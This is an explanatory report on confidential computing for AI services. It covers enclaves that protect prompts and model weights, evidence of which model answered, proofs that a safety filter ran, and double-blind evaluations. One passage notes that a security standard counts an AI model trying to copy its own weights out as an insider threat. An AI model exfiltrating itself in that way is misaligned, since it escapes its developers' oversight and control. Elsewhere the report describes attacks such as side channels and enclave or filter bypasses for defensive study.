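Verity's rule about the current request addresses a leak that ordinary memory checks can miss. Suppose Alice sends a medical record and Bob then uses the same service. If the program reads working data left over from Alice's request, her record could influence Bob's answer, even though every memory access was valid. Verity's proof rules this out and also covers the reuse of private memory between requests. Venice's message format lacked a guarantee like Verity's rule about the encrypted channel.

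Bastion's rule would exclude the program in Kang's example that quietly logs prompts to a file. The proof covers what llama2.c puts into the pipe, which carries data from one program to another. The receiving program could still keep a copy of that data, so somebody has to check that program too.

Both designs also depend on attestation. The enclave must isolate the software and measure it correctly. Before sending anything, the hospital's computer must confirm that the measurement and the connection key belong to the verified program. The mathematical description of the software must also match what the machine does. If a company ran the verified program on a server with its protections switched off, as happened at Phala, the proof would not keep the notes private.

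The hospital's 70-billion-parameter model is more than 100 times the size of Verity's and ten times the size of Bastion's. The complexity of production software may be a bigger obstacle than model size, since Bastion's proof already holds for any weights that fit the layout. llama2.c is a compact program that answers one prompt at a time on an ordinary processor, whereas a production server such as SGLang handles many users at once, spreads models across GPUs and changes often. Neither proof covers SGLang, so neither would have prevented the attack on NEAR AI. Developers could start with the proxy that decrypts prompts, since it is much smaller than the model server and a bug in it can do just as much damage.

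### What timing and message sizes reveal

Even software without bugs can leak information through side channels, such as the timing of its work and the size of its messages. The host carries the hospital's encrypted traffic, so it can see when each message passes and how long it is. Encryption usually adds only a fixed number of bytes to a message, so if a service sends each word of a summary separately, the message for "malignant" will be three bytes longer than the one for "benign". One message reveals little, since many words have nine letters, but a long sequence of lengths narrows down what the text could be.

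The service can pad all messages to the same size and send them at regular intervals. It can also wait until the whole summary is ready before sending it, although the doctor then sees nothing until the end. An observer could still see the total length and the time taken unless the service also padded short summaries and delayed quick ones.

Other customers on the same server may also be able to detect such clues. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, studied a machine in which two customers had separate GPUs but shared the controller for main memory. One customer, the attacker, repeatedly read its own private block of memory and timed each read. These reads slowed down when the other customer's model sent data to main memory, so the attacker could tell how long the model had been generating an answer.

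The attacker could use that duration to rank answers by length almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99. Without seeing the prompt, the attacker could also tell whether the model had refused another customer's request, because some models give much shorter answers when they refuse. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for refusals and ordinary answers, reached 95.5% in the best case.

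The attack worked on models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters that kept part of their data in main memory and wrote to it steadily. A production setup that sent data in bursts did not leak enough to exploit, and the full attack failed on about a third of the model processes the researchers tried. They did not test enclaves. Data for a confidential GPU also passes through main memory, in the bounce buffers, but it is unknown whether this creates a strong enough signal.

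Putting the two customers on separate memory controllers almost eliminated the signal. The hospital could get the same protection by renting a whole server, at a higher price. The host could still time the hospital's traffic, so the service would still need to disguise the size and timing of its messages.

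## Keeping model weights from the machine's host

The model owner's weights stay on the server for as long as the service runs, while the hospital's notes pass through in seconds. If the weights are stolen even once, the owner loses control of them for good. According to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research institute RAND, a thief could then use the model without restrictions or monitoring.

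### From the trained model to the GPU

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a reference design for protecting weights with an enclave. For the 140 GB model, it would work as follows.

1. Encrypt the weights. The owner encrypts the file with a random 32-byte data key. AES-GCM, a widely used cipher, can encrypt only about 69 GB as one message, so the owner splits the file into at least three pieces. The owner then encrypts, or "wraps", the data key with another key. That wrapping key stays in a key service, which decrypts data keys for anyone its policy allows.

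2. Store the encrypted weights with the operator. The file and the wrapped data key can go into the cloud company's ordinary storage.

3. Approve one program. This program decrypts the weights, loads the model and answers prompts. It contains no secrets and can load many different models, so it may not need frequent changes. The owner reads the source code to make sure that the program never sends weights out, and the hospital wants the same assurance about its notes. Neither should have to rely on the other's build, so they need a reproducible one. The owner then adds the program's measurement to the key service's policy.

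4. Check the attestation. The enclave makes a temporary pair of keys and includes the public one in its signed report. The key service makes much the same checks as the hospital.

5. Release the key. The key service unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the enclave's temporary public key and sends it. The host carries this message but cannot open it.

6. Load the GPUs. The program decrypts the weights inside the confidential virtual machine, and NVIDIA's driver encrypts them again for the trip to the GPU.

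7. Rotate or withdraw the key. The owner replaces keys from time to time and removes retired programs from the policy.

A readable copy of the weights could exist at several points along the way:

| Stage | Where a plain copy could exist | What limits the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | Training machines, saved versions, backups, researchers' computers | The owner's general security |
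| Encryption | The machine that encrypts the file, and the original file afterwards | Deleting the original, or encrypting inside an enclave |
| Storage | None, but a thief can keep the encrypted file and wait for the key to leak | Strong encryption and well-guarded keys |
| Key release | None, but anyone who gets the data key can make one from the encrypted file | Attestation and the key service's policy |
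| Decryption | The confidential virtual machine, and the operator's disk if the program writes temporary files there | Isolation, and a program that writes no such files |
| Answering prompts | GPU memory | The GPU's access controls |

Replacing the wrapping key is quick, because the key service only has to re-encrypt the 32-byte data key. If the data key itself has leaked, the owner has to re-encrypt all 140 GB with a new one, and a thief who kept the old file can still open it.

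Withdrawing approval stops new enclaves from getting the key, but any enclave already running still has the weights in memory. The owner can write the program to request approval again every day and erase the weights if it receives no reply.

If the owner forgets to withdraw approval from a program with a known flaw, an attacker who controls the server can start that program, pass attestation and take the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack.

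### Who can change the rules for releasing the key

The most convenient key service is the cloud company's own, because it may already be able to check enclaves. But an owner who uses it trusts the cloud company with both the encrypted weights and the means to decrypt them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over the owner's administrator account at Amazon, finds the encrypted file and the key that protects it, and edits the policy to give themselves permission to decrypt. This attack succeeds even though the enclave's hardware works correctly, because the attacker never has to touch it.

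The owner can instead run the key service on its own machine, outside that cloud. The owner's engineers then have to build it securely and check attestation reports correctly, which Meta's developers at first failed to do in several ways. This arrangement takes the policy out of the cloud company's control, but the model owner's own administrators can still change it, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic seem to go too far in saying that it eliminates the risk of an attacker editing the policy. A dishonest administrator could approve the measurement of a program that writes the weights to disk, without needing to see the key.

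Security therefore depends on who can change the policy as well as where the key service runs. RAND recommends that at least two people approve any change to sensitive code. For its higher security levels, it also recommends logs that the hardware prevents anyone from editing and a waiting period of at least 24 hours, so that colleagues have time to notice a malicious change. The owner could apply the same rules to the key policy. The owner can also keep the key service disconnected except when a server needs the key. The hospital's server needs it only at startup, so the service could stay offline most of the time.

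A third option is to run the key service inside the enclave. The enclave generates the key and never exports it, so no outside administrator can release it. However, some enclaves have no permanent storage of their own, and a key held only in memory is lost when the machine restarts. One workaround is to keep an enclave running at all times just to hold the key.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed experts from AI companies, national security agencies and the security industry, and defined five levels of protection for weights. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

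| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Some of its measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Encrypted storage and access logs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights kept only on servers, with keys in a key management system |
| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Few copies, and software that makes the weights hard to copy |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Confidential computing, and hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
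| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, or a tamper-proof device made for AI |

At level 4, RAND assumes that attackers know of many software flaws that nobody has fixed, so it no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at critical points. An enclave would keep the weights from an attacker who had taken over the server's operating system, and RAND found "overwhelming consensus" among its experts that confidential computing was important. It attaches three conditions:

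- The enclave must resist physical attacks.
- The key that encrypts the weights must be generated inside the enclave and stored only there.
- The enclave must run only signed code that somebody has specified and audited in advance, and this code may output nothing except the model's response.

The condition on keys rules out the usual form of key release, in which an outside service holds the key. Of the three places a key service could run, only the enclave meets the condition.

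RAND treats the enclave as one layer of security among several. It calls for four independent layers at security level 4 and eight at level 5, each of which should hold even if all the others fail.

One such layer is a physical cap on how much data can leave the protected machines, for example 5% of the size of the weights per year. Without a cap, an intruder inside the enclave could send out all 140 GB of the model's weights in under two minutes over a 10-gigabit connection. A cap of 7 GB a year would extend that to 20 years. RAND advises assuming that a thief would settle for a copy compressed to four bits per weight. That copy would be 35 GB, so a safer cap would be 1.75 GB a year.

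If the hospital asks for 500 summaries a day of 300 tokens each, at about four bytes per token, it receives 0.22 GB a year, well within the safer cap, but ten such hospitals would exceed it. The method works better for the largest models, which take up terabytes. RAND's experts disagreed about whether it is practical.

### How far developers had come by the end of 2026

In a mid-2024 report, RAND described confidential computing on GPUs as not ready for production. Companies now sell services that use it, and NVIDIA's newest system extends the protection across a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 processors, according to VentureBeat. But RAND's three conditions are harder to meet.

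*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of requirements for level 5. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose contributors include security leaders from OpenAI and Anthropic. The draft assumes attackers comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. It notes that chip makers still exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to stop. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation also depends on the processor's enclave, so an attacker who breaks the processor's protection can gain access to the GPU too.

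The draft also describes how an attacker might combine approved operations to steal weights, a threat that checking signed code does not fully address. For example, an operation that copies data within the GPU's memory could move weights into the space reserved for answers, and another could then send them out. Thiergart and colleagues see promise in a research design called Ascend-CC, which attests the order of operations as well as the code. Developers could also merge operations into larger units and verify that no combination of them can leak data. New security features take years to get into chips, so the task force wants developers to press manufacturers for them now. It aims to make level 5 achievable by 2028 or 2029.

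Leading developers are well short of that. On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that two people familiar with security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic placed both companies at or just below level 3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). That is enough to keep out criminal groups, but not skilled hackers working for a government. The rating covers every way of stealing the weights, so adopting enclaves alone would not raise it. AI companies are also hiring from US intelligence agencies to counter state espionage (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

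Keeping weights from the host is harder when a model runs on several kinds of chip. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google and NVIDIA, which have different security designs. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a newsletter by elsiejang1, points out that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre that holds them.

### A rented cloud, a hospital basement and the developer's own staff

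The model owner could use the same enclave in three settings, but it would be guarding against different people in each.

| | Rented cloud | Customer's premises | Developer's own data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the machine | Cloud company | Hospital | Developer's staff |
| Who might take the weights | Cloud staff, or intruders in the cloud | Hospital administrators | Employees, or anyone using their logins |
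| Best place for the key service | The owner's own machine, outside that cloud | The owner's own machine, reached over the internet | Inside the enclave |
| Main remaining weakness | Administrators who control the key policy | Long, unobserved access to the server | Copies left over from training, and staff who control the program and its keys |

If the hospital ran the model in its own building, its notes would never have to leave. But the model's owner would have to give the hospital the weights, and the hospital could copy them and stop paying. In a design NVIDIA has published for this situation, the owner's key service can have NVIDIA's and Intel's services check the attestation reports. If the reports pass, the software in the enclave receives a token, which it exchanges for the key that decrypts the weights.

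The hospital also has reason to distrust the owner's program, which might contain malicious code. In NVIDIA's design, the program runs in its own small virtual machine without sharing the core of the server's operating system, so a fault or an attack is less likely to spread to the hospital's other systems. The owner can stop the service by refusing to release the key the next time the server starts. But the owner has no guards in the building, so protection against physical attack matters more here than in a cloud company's data centre.

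Other companies are working on how to deliver weights to such customers. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes exploratory work with Tinfoil, in which the owner ships the weights as an encrypted and signed container image, a standard package for cloud software. In September 2026, OPAQUE introduced an open standard for tying weights to approved hardware. Its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of reports from real chips (Pogorelec, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, 2026), so it did not test the protection on working hardware.

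Guarding weights from the developer's own staff is the hardest of the three, because researchers need to work with the weights. Many common tools for debugging a model or studying its inner workings give the user full access to them. Even a program that returns only one weight at a time can be risky, because somebody could run it 70 billion times and copy an entire model with 70 billion weights.

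RAND suggests several ways for staff to work with the weights without being able to take a copy. They can use a few functions that the security team has checked, or run any code they like on a machine that limits its output. They can also work freely on an isolated network in a room that no storage device may enter or leave. At level 3, RAND would let at most 100 people use the limited machines, 50 use the isolated network and 20 make copies of the weights. Some of its experts thought only a few dozen people should have any access, while others thought so small a number was unnecessary or unworkable.

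RAND gives the example of an output limit of 1 GB a month for each researcher, which it chose with models of a terabyte or more in mind. The limit protects the 70-billion-parameter model less, because five researchers working together could take the 35 GB compressed version in seven months.

The task force's draft uses "Weight Enclave" for something larger than a hardware enclave. It is an isolated part of a network, inside a single building, that contains every machine with direct access to the weights. Only signed code runs there, and a physical limit on bandwidth slows any theft. Larger transfers must go on encrypted drives. Critical operations need two people's approval, and staff with the most access go through the strictest vetting. The draft also counts an AI model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider. It contains no measures specifically against this, but many of the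 defences against spies would apply.

A hardware enclave protects the weights from the developer's staff only if no single employee can change both the approved program and the key policy, and no unencrypted copy of the weights is left over from training. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either destroying the unencrypted weights as soon as the encrypted copy is ready or training the model inside an enclave from the start. With the second approach, the developer might never have direct access to its own weights.

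### What enclaves do not prevent

An enclave protects only the copy of the weights inside it, so a thief could instead steal a copy from a backup or a training machine. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, a leader of the SL5 Task Force said that AI companies sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. Side channels can also reveal information about the weights, so RAND's level 5 calls for running times that do not depend on the weights' values.

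A competitor may not need the weights if it can learn how the developer trained the model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that this knowledge is spread across source code, documents, messages and people's heads, so a developer can't secure it the way it would secure a single file. An employee can pass some of it on in a short conversation.

Customers can also copy much of a model's behaviour by collecting many of its prompts and answers and training another model to imitate them, a method known as distillation. At 500 notes a day, the hospital would have 182,500 examples after a year. A model trained on them might summarise patient notes well, though it would not gain all the original's abilities. American AI companies have warned the authorities about distillation by foreign competitors. According to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated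 distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026), developers may be able to stop direct attempts fairly easily, but it is harder to stop competitors from buying conversations that other people have had with a model.

RAND's defences include limiting how many requests each customer can make, blocking suspicious prompts and making small random changes to answers. RAND considers these less reliable than most of its other recommendations. Private prompts make them harder to apply, because the model owner cannot read the hospital's requests to check for distillation. The owner can still limit the number of requests, but would need a filter inside the enclave, like those for detecting misuse, to look for suspicious patterns.

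## Proving to a customer which model answered

The hospital pays for a particular model but receives only summaries. The company serving the model could answer with a cheaper one and keep the difference. A compressed copy of the same model is an especially tempting substitute. Storing each parameter in four bits instead of 16 shrinks the hospital's model from 140 GB to about 35 GB, so it fits on a cheaper GPU. The compressed copy can also answer faster, because the GPU reads less data for each token. Its summaries might look much the same, apart from an occasional extra mistake.

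A provider can also save money while using the right weights, by skipping some of the model's layers, cutting off part of a long prompt, shortening the model's reasoning, or returning a stored answer to a similar question. In *FlashProve-Next*, a proposal for proving what ran, Song (2026) notes that customers cannot detect these shortcuts from the text alone if the provider takes them on few enough requests.

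### What a customer can learn by testing the answers

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried to detect model swaps with software alone. They considered providers that compressed the model, used a different one for a random share of requests, or served the promised model only when they noticed a test.

A customer can send the same prompts many times to the service and to a copy of the model known to be genuine, then test statistically whether both sets of answers could come from the same model. These tests needed many queries and missed subtle substitutions. Comparing the service's score on a standard benchmark with the published score is simpler, but a provider that recognises the benchmark questions can send them to the real model and everything else to a cheaper one.

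Log probabilities, which are the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next token, expressed on a logarithmic scale, reveal more about which model answered than the text does, but many services do not release them. They also vary between runs of the same model because a busy server groups requests differently each time, which changes how its sums round. In production settings, this variation made the test fail.

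Cai and colleagues call software-only methods "fundamentally unreliable", which seems a little harsh for models with published weights. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of security for AI services, describes model equality testing, which compares a service's answers with those from reference weights. With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it detected the typical distortion about three times in four. A test like this could discourage wholesale substitution, but it cannot show which model wrote a particular patient's summary. If the weights are secret, the customer can only compare the service's answers with its earlier ones, which might reveal a change but not whether the original answers came from the right model.

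Resellers are somewhat easier to check. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) presents a test that records how often each known model gives each possible answer to a set of probe questions. An auditor puts the same questions to the reseller and works out which model best explains the replies, or what share of them came from a different model. The auditor needs reference answers from a source known to be honest, so the method suits a customer who trusts the original developer but doubts the reseller.

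Cai and colleagues recommend enclaves instead, and found that they slowed the model only modestly. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) measured an added delay of just under 1% for a 32-billion-parameter model on an H100, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens. Customers benefit only if the provider passes the evidence on to them, and few of the largest providers do. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* reported that neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock offered enclave-protected inference through the interfaces customers use to send prompts, and that Anthropic and OpenAI did not document any. OpenAI has since started its small pilot.

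### What the evidence has to cover

The hospital could connect to a genuine enclave, complete the usual checks and still get the wrong model, because much of what determines an answer is not part of the server program. Each item in this table closes off a different way to cheat:

| Item the evidence covers | What the provider could do without it |
|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | Load a smaller or compressed model |
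| Number format | Load the approved 16-bit file, then compress it in memory |
| Server program | Skip layers, shorten prompts or return stored answers |
| System prompt, the hidden instructions placed before the user's text | Tell the model to write less or to favour certain products |
| Generation settings | Cut the reasoning allowance or change how the server picks each token |
| GPU paired with the processor | Send the work to a GPU outside the protected machine |
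| This request and this answer | Attach genuine evidence from another conversation |

The number format needs its own entry because common server programs can compress weights as they load them. A correct hash of the file on disk would not reveal this.

### Telling the 140 GB copy from the 35 GB copy

Suppose the model owner keeps both copies on the server's disk, and one server program can load either. The measurement covers only that program, so it is the same whichever copy the program loads.

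The model owner signs a list of the approved weight files, with the size and SHA-256 hash of each. The server program contains the owner's public key, so the measurement covers the key too. As the program loads the weights, it hashes every file and stops if one is missing or doesn't match the list. It also adds the list's hash to the data that the hardware signs.

The signature alone would not be enough. The owner may have signed a second list for the 4-bit copy, perhaps for customers who pay less, and the program would accept that list too. The hospital therefore has to compare the list's hash with the one for the version it agreed to buy. With invented hashes, shortened to four characters, the two cases look like this:

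| | 16-bit copy | 4-bit copy |
|---|---|---|
| Size of weights | 140 GB | About 35 GB |
| Measurement of the server program | a41c | a41c |
| Hash of the signed list | 7be0 | d952 |
| Hospital checks the program only | Accepts | Accepts |
| Hospital checks the program and expects list 7be0 | Accepts | Rejects |

The cloud company controls the disk, so if the program hashes a file and then reads it again to load it, the company could still switch the contents between the two reads. To prevent this, the program has to hash the same bytes it loads.

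Tinfoil's *How Tinfoil Proves Exactly What Model Is Running* (2026) describes a tool, Modelwrap, that does this with a Merkle tree. Modelwrap divides the weights into blocks of 4 KB and hashes each one. It then hashes those hashes in groups of 128, and repeats this until a single 32-byte root hash remains. For the hospital's model, the numbers of hashes at each level are roughly

34 million → 267,000 → 2,087 → 17 → 1

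Changing any bit in the 140 GB changes the root. The hashes add about 0.8% to the stored size, or 1.1 GB here.

Tinfoil includes the root hash in the startup settings that the processor measures, so the report commits the enclave to specific weights before it loads them. A part of Linux called dm-verity then checks each block as the model server reads it, and returns an error instead of data if the block does not match. This requires no changes to the model server. Android phones have used the same mechanism since 2013 to detect altered system files. According to Tinfoil's documentation, the root hash also goes into a public configuration file, and the resulting measurements go into a transparency log.

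In Tinfoil's tests, checking every block made loading from a fast disk take about 80% longer. The delay usually happens once, when the server starts, and has no effect on answers after the weights reach the GPU.

Anyone can download a public model, compute its root hash and compare it with the one in the enclave's report. For a private model, as for unpublished software, the hash shows only that nothing has changed, and the weights could be worthless. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) describes a provider that commits to weights specially constructed to make much of the model's supposed computation trivial. The provider can truthfully prove that it ran the committed weights, but they are not the model the customer had in mind. The attack concerns cryptographic proofs, but a hash in an enclave's report has the same limit. The hospital needs the regulator, or another outside party, to confirm that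 the hash belongs to the model that passed clinical evaluation.

### Tying the evidence to one answer

A hardware report made when the server starts does not by itself show where a later answer came from. Requesting a new report with every answer would work but adds a delay. *KNOX* (2026), a design for checking that AI agents follow regulations, generates a signing key inside the enclave at startup and includes the public half in the hardware's report. The enclave can then sign records of its work without requesting another report, and KNOX's record of each inference includes a hash of the model's weights.

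For the hospital, the enclave could sign

*H*(*L* ‖ *c* ‖ *n* ‖ *x* ‖ *r*)

where *L* is the hash of the weight list, *c* covers the system prompt and settings, *n* is a fresh random number, *x* is the request and *r* is the answer. The hospital's software computes the same hash from the summary it received. If the provider has edited the summary, or attached a signature made for another request, the check fails.

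The hospital has to make this comparison with the text it receives. *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (2026) warns that a company could run an attested model correctly and then change its outputs outside the enclave. An auditor who checked only the enclave's signed records would find every signature valid, even though customers were receiving the changed outputs.

The evidence also has to connect the processor with the GPU. Otherwise the provider could show a report from a protected GPU and send the hospital's request to a different one. The measured program can prevent this by sending work only over its encrypted link to the GPU it checked at startup. Fortanix, a security company, uses the term "composite attestation" for joining the processor and GPU reports in one chain.

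If the hospital buys access through a reseller, it also needs proof of the reseller's connection to the company running the model. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) cites a design called the Attested Gateway Runtime, which signs evidence of where a gateway sent a request and what came back. The hospital would then know which company answered, but it would still need that company's evidence about the model.

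### An audit of six enclave services

In *Attested Code, Unattested Behavior*, Daniel Kang's research group audited six enclave-based AI inference systems and found nine recurring classes of failure. For example, Kang says verification could pass when the model did not match, when nobody had checked the generation settings, or when there was no evidence that the processor and GPU had taken part in the same inference.

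In the first case, the hospital could receive summaries from the 35 GB copy while its verification software reported success. If the software doesn't check the settings, the right model could run with too little room to reason about a complicated patient. If the evidence does not connect the two chips, an attested processor could pass on results from a GPU that the hospital has no reason to trust. An attacker would not need to break the hardware for any of these, because the software never checks the missing fact.

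The hospital can look for the same faults before relying on a service by following Trail of Bits' advice to test with deliberately bad inputs. For example, the model owner could load the 4-bit copy on a test server or lower the limit on answer length, and the hospital's software should then refuse to connect. If it connects anyway, the evidence does not cover what the hospital thinks it does.

### Proving that a safety filter ran

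Some customers care less about the exact model than about the rules around it. Suppose a developer offers an AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out tasks, and advertises that a filter blocks harmful answers. The developer wants to keep the agent's instructions secret, so users cannot check the agent for the filter themselves. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) shows how the developer can use an enclave to prove the filter is there.

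The developer puts the filter, or guardrail, in an open-source program that handles everything going into and out of the agent. The enclave measures this program as it loads and then receives the private agent. When a user sends a request *x*, the program runs the agent with the filter and produces a response *r*. It then asks the hardware to sign a report containing its own measurement and

*d* = *H*(*x*, *r*)

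The user compares the measurement with the published program and recomputes *d* from the request and response. The agent stays secret because the user does not need to check it.

The researchers built this for agents running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. In their tests, the checks caught all ten attempts to change a line of the filter's code, all 100 attempts to alter a random byte of the report and all 100 attempts to rewrite the response.

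Running the filter and generating responses took 25% to 38% longer than on an ordinary server. The paper gives an average overhead of 34%, although its four measurements average about 30%. Producing a report took another 98 milliseconds, and checking one took 5 milliseconds. The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for an ordinary one that could run the agent, mainly because Nitro has to hold the whole filter program and its operating system in memory. Running it continuously for a month would cost about $140 instead of $8.

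The proof shows only that the filter ran. The filter may have been wrong, so a user could receive a dangerous answer with a valid proof. In the same experiments, Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe, caught 54% of the unsafe messages, and 41% of the messages it flagged were harmless.

A dishonest developer can also use the public copy of the filter to find harmful answers that get through. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that shows its proof while misleading readers. The private agent might also bypass the filter if it can run commands inside the enclave. The researchers suggest letting the developer add only text instructions that cannot run as code, and warn against advertising the system as proof of safety.

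Their test setup also brings back the problem of model substitution. The program in the enclave sent messages to Llama Guard through OpenRouter, and called GPT-5.1, the agent's underlying model, over the internet. The report can prove that the measured program made those calls as stated. To know that Llama Guard did the filtering, the user has to trust the companies that answered, or ask them for their own attestation.

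### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. The model owner publishes a commitment to the weights, which fixes them without disclosing them. With each answer, the owner sends a proof that the committed weights produced it. The customer can check the proof on an ordinary computer and does not have to trust Intel, AMD or NVIDIA.

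Producing the proof takes far more computation than producing the answer. *From Models to Services* reports that a system called zkLLM takes less than 15 minutes per proof for models with up to 13 billion parameters. At close to 15 minutes each, proofs for the hospital's 500 daily notes would take about 125 hours of computation per day, for a model less than a fifth the size of the hospital's. Song considers FlashProve the most efficient full system. Its proving time per GPU is about 71 to 93 times the time a server with eight H100s takes to process the prompt.

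Most of these proofs also cover a different version of the model from the one companies run. The proven version uses whole numbers, because these suit the mathematics, while real servers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round the rest. Over a long answer, the two versions can diverge and pick different words, which leaves an honest provider without a valid proof for the answer it gave.

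Song's own design checks the calculation the server really ran, and allows for rounding at each step. To save work, it proves only a random sample of steps. If a share *s* of the work is wrong, the chance that *k* random checks all miss it is

(1 − *s*)^*k*

If half the work is wrong, the chance that 105 checks all miss it is about 1 in 4 × 10³¹. The chance has to be this small because a dishonest provider could keep trying until it drew a sample that missed the wrong work, and Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts. The design uses three such groups, or 315 checks in all.

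At this setting, a provider could skip almost half of the computation on every request and still pass. Song argues that common forms of cheating affect much more than half, since sending a request to a cheaper model makes every step wrong. Lowering the threshold to 10% would require 2,073 checks and about 6.6 times as much proving. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes another sampling method, which extends to a 70-billion-parameter model but also has trouble with small frauds. At the 70-billion-parameter settings, a provider that can retry until it gets a favorable sample needs an average of 1.019 attempts to hide one false step. The system can instead take the random choice from an outside source, which prevents the provider from redrawing the sample.

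Even sampled proofs are slow for now. With 153 checks, a proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a model less than a hundredth the size of the hospital's, took 450 seconds on a GPU. Song tested larger models in a more limited way and has not yet proved that this faster version hides all the information it should. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) also describes verifiable inference as not ready for production with the largest models.

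### Running the computation again

Someone else can also check which model answered by repeating part of the work. In TOPLOC, the provider saves a compact fingerprint of the model's intermediate values with each answer. A checker runs the same model on the same text and compares fingerprints, allowing for harmless rounding differences. According to *From Models to Services*, this can reveal a change of model, prompt or number format. The checker already has the answer, so it can process all the tokens together instead of generating them one by one.

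A random sample can be small if the provider cannot predict it. Suppose the provider secretly uses the 4-bit copy for 10% of the hospital's notes, and a checker repeats ten of the 500 notes each day. After five days, the chance that at least one of the 50 repeated notes came from the wrong copy is

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%

The checks would repeat only 2% of the hospital's workload.

Song points out that these methods work when the checker has the weights, the full prompt and the random seed used to choose the words. But the model owner does not want to hand over its weights, and the hospital does not want another company reading its notes. Having several companies repeat the calculation and compare results works only if at least one of them is honest. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* cites AFTUNE, a system that checks sampled parts of a private model's work inside an enclave. This protects the secrets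 but again requires trusting the hardware.

| Method | Cost | What stays secret | What the customer has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave | Often a few percent for large models with suitable software | Prompts and weights | Chip manufacturer, hardware and measured software |
| Full zero-knowledge proof | About 71 to 93 times the prompt-reading time with FlashProve | Weights, but the provider can read the prompt | The mathematics and the software that checks the proof |
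| Sampled zero-knowledge proof | 450 seconds for a 0.6-billion-parameter model in Song's test | Weights, once Song proves the fast version secure | The same, and that cheating below the threshold does not matter |
| Repeated computation | Up to one extra run for each checked request | Nothing from the checker, unless it works inside an enclave | An honest checker |

Mathematical proofs would suit a provider that uses several kinds of chip. Song objects that enclave attestation ties a service to particular confidential GPUs and does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, whereas a proof does not depend on who made the processor. But a proof that the right model answered would still leave the hospital's notes readable to the company running the model. An enclave can protect the notes and identify the model at a cost the hospital can afford today, if the evidence includes the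 weights and the hospital trusts the chip manufacturers' claims about the hardware.

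## Letting auditors and regulators check a model without receiving it

A regulator can use a hash to check which model the hospital is using, but somebody still has to test whether that model is fit for patients. Suppose the regulator hires an auditor, who invents 500 patient files containing traps, such as two drugs that are dangerous together. The model owner will not hand over the weights, because a copy could leak. The auditor will not share the files either, because the owner could train the next version of the model on them, and its score would rise even if it were no safer.

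In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) of Google DeepMind call this second problem benchmark contamination and compare it to a student who has seen the exam paper in advance. Until now, outside testers have mostly relied on contracts and promises not to log their questions.

### Two secrets in one enclave

An enclave lets a model's owner and an auditor run a test without revealing the model or the test files to each other. Both first approve the program that will run the test. Each then checks the enclave's report to confirm that it is running that program, and encrypts the model or files so that only the enclave can decrypt them. The program runs the model on the auditor's files and releases only the score, with a signed statement of what produced it.

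In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first such test of a company's proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested it with unreleased questions from MLCommons, an industry group that maintains benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested it with its own questions. PySyft, software from the non-profit OpenMined, handled each side's submissions and approvals. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see the questions or answers, and the testers could not see the model's weights.

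The technical report *Double Blind Evals* (2026) says the model ran in an H100 enclave on Google's own cloud. The testers' questions were therefore on a computer owned by the company under test, and only the enclave kept Google from reading them. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, advises against relying on enclaves when the provider itself may be hostile. Google also kept its inference code secret, so the testers could not read it to check for leaks. The surrounding software therefore has to stop that code from sending anything out.

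In an earlier trial in 2024, OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute rehearsed the procedure without any real secrets, using GPT-2 (an old public model) and public biology questions. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes that trial, which also used an H100.

### Attestable Audits, step by step

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, add a public record, so that people who took no part in the test can rely on its result. Their design has three stages:

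1. Preparation. This stage is for models too large for the test machine. The owner sends the encrypted weights to an enclave, which compresses them and hashes both versions. It publishes a signed statement that one came from the other, and returns the compressed copy to the owner in encrypted form.

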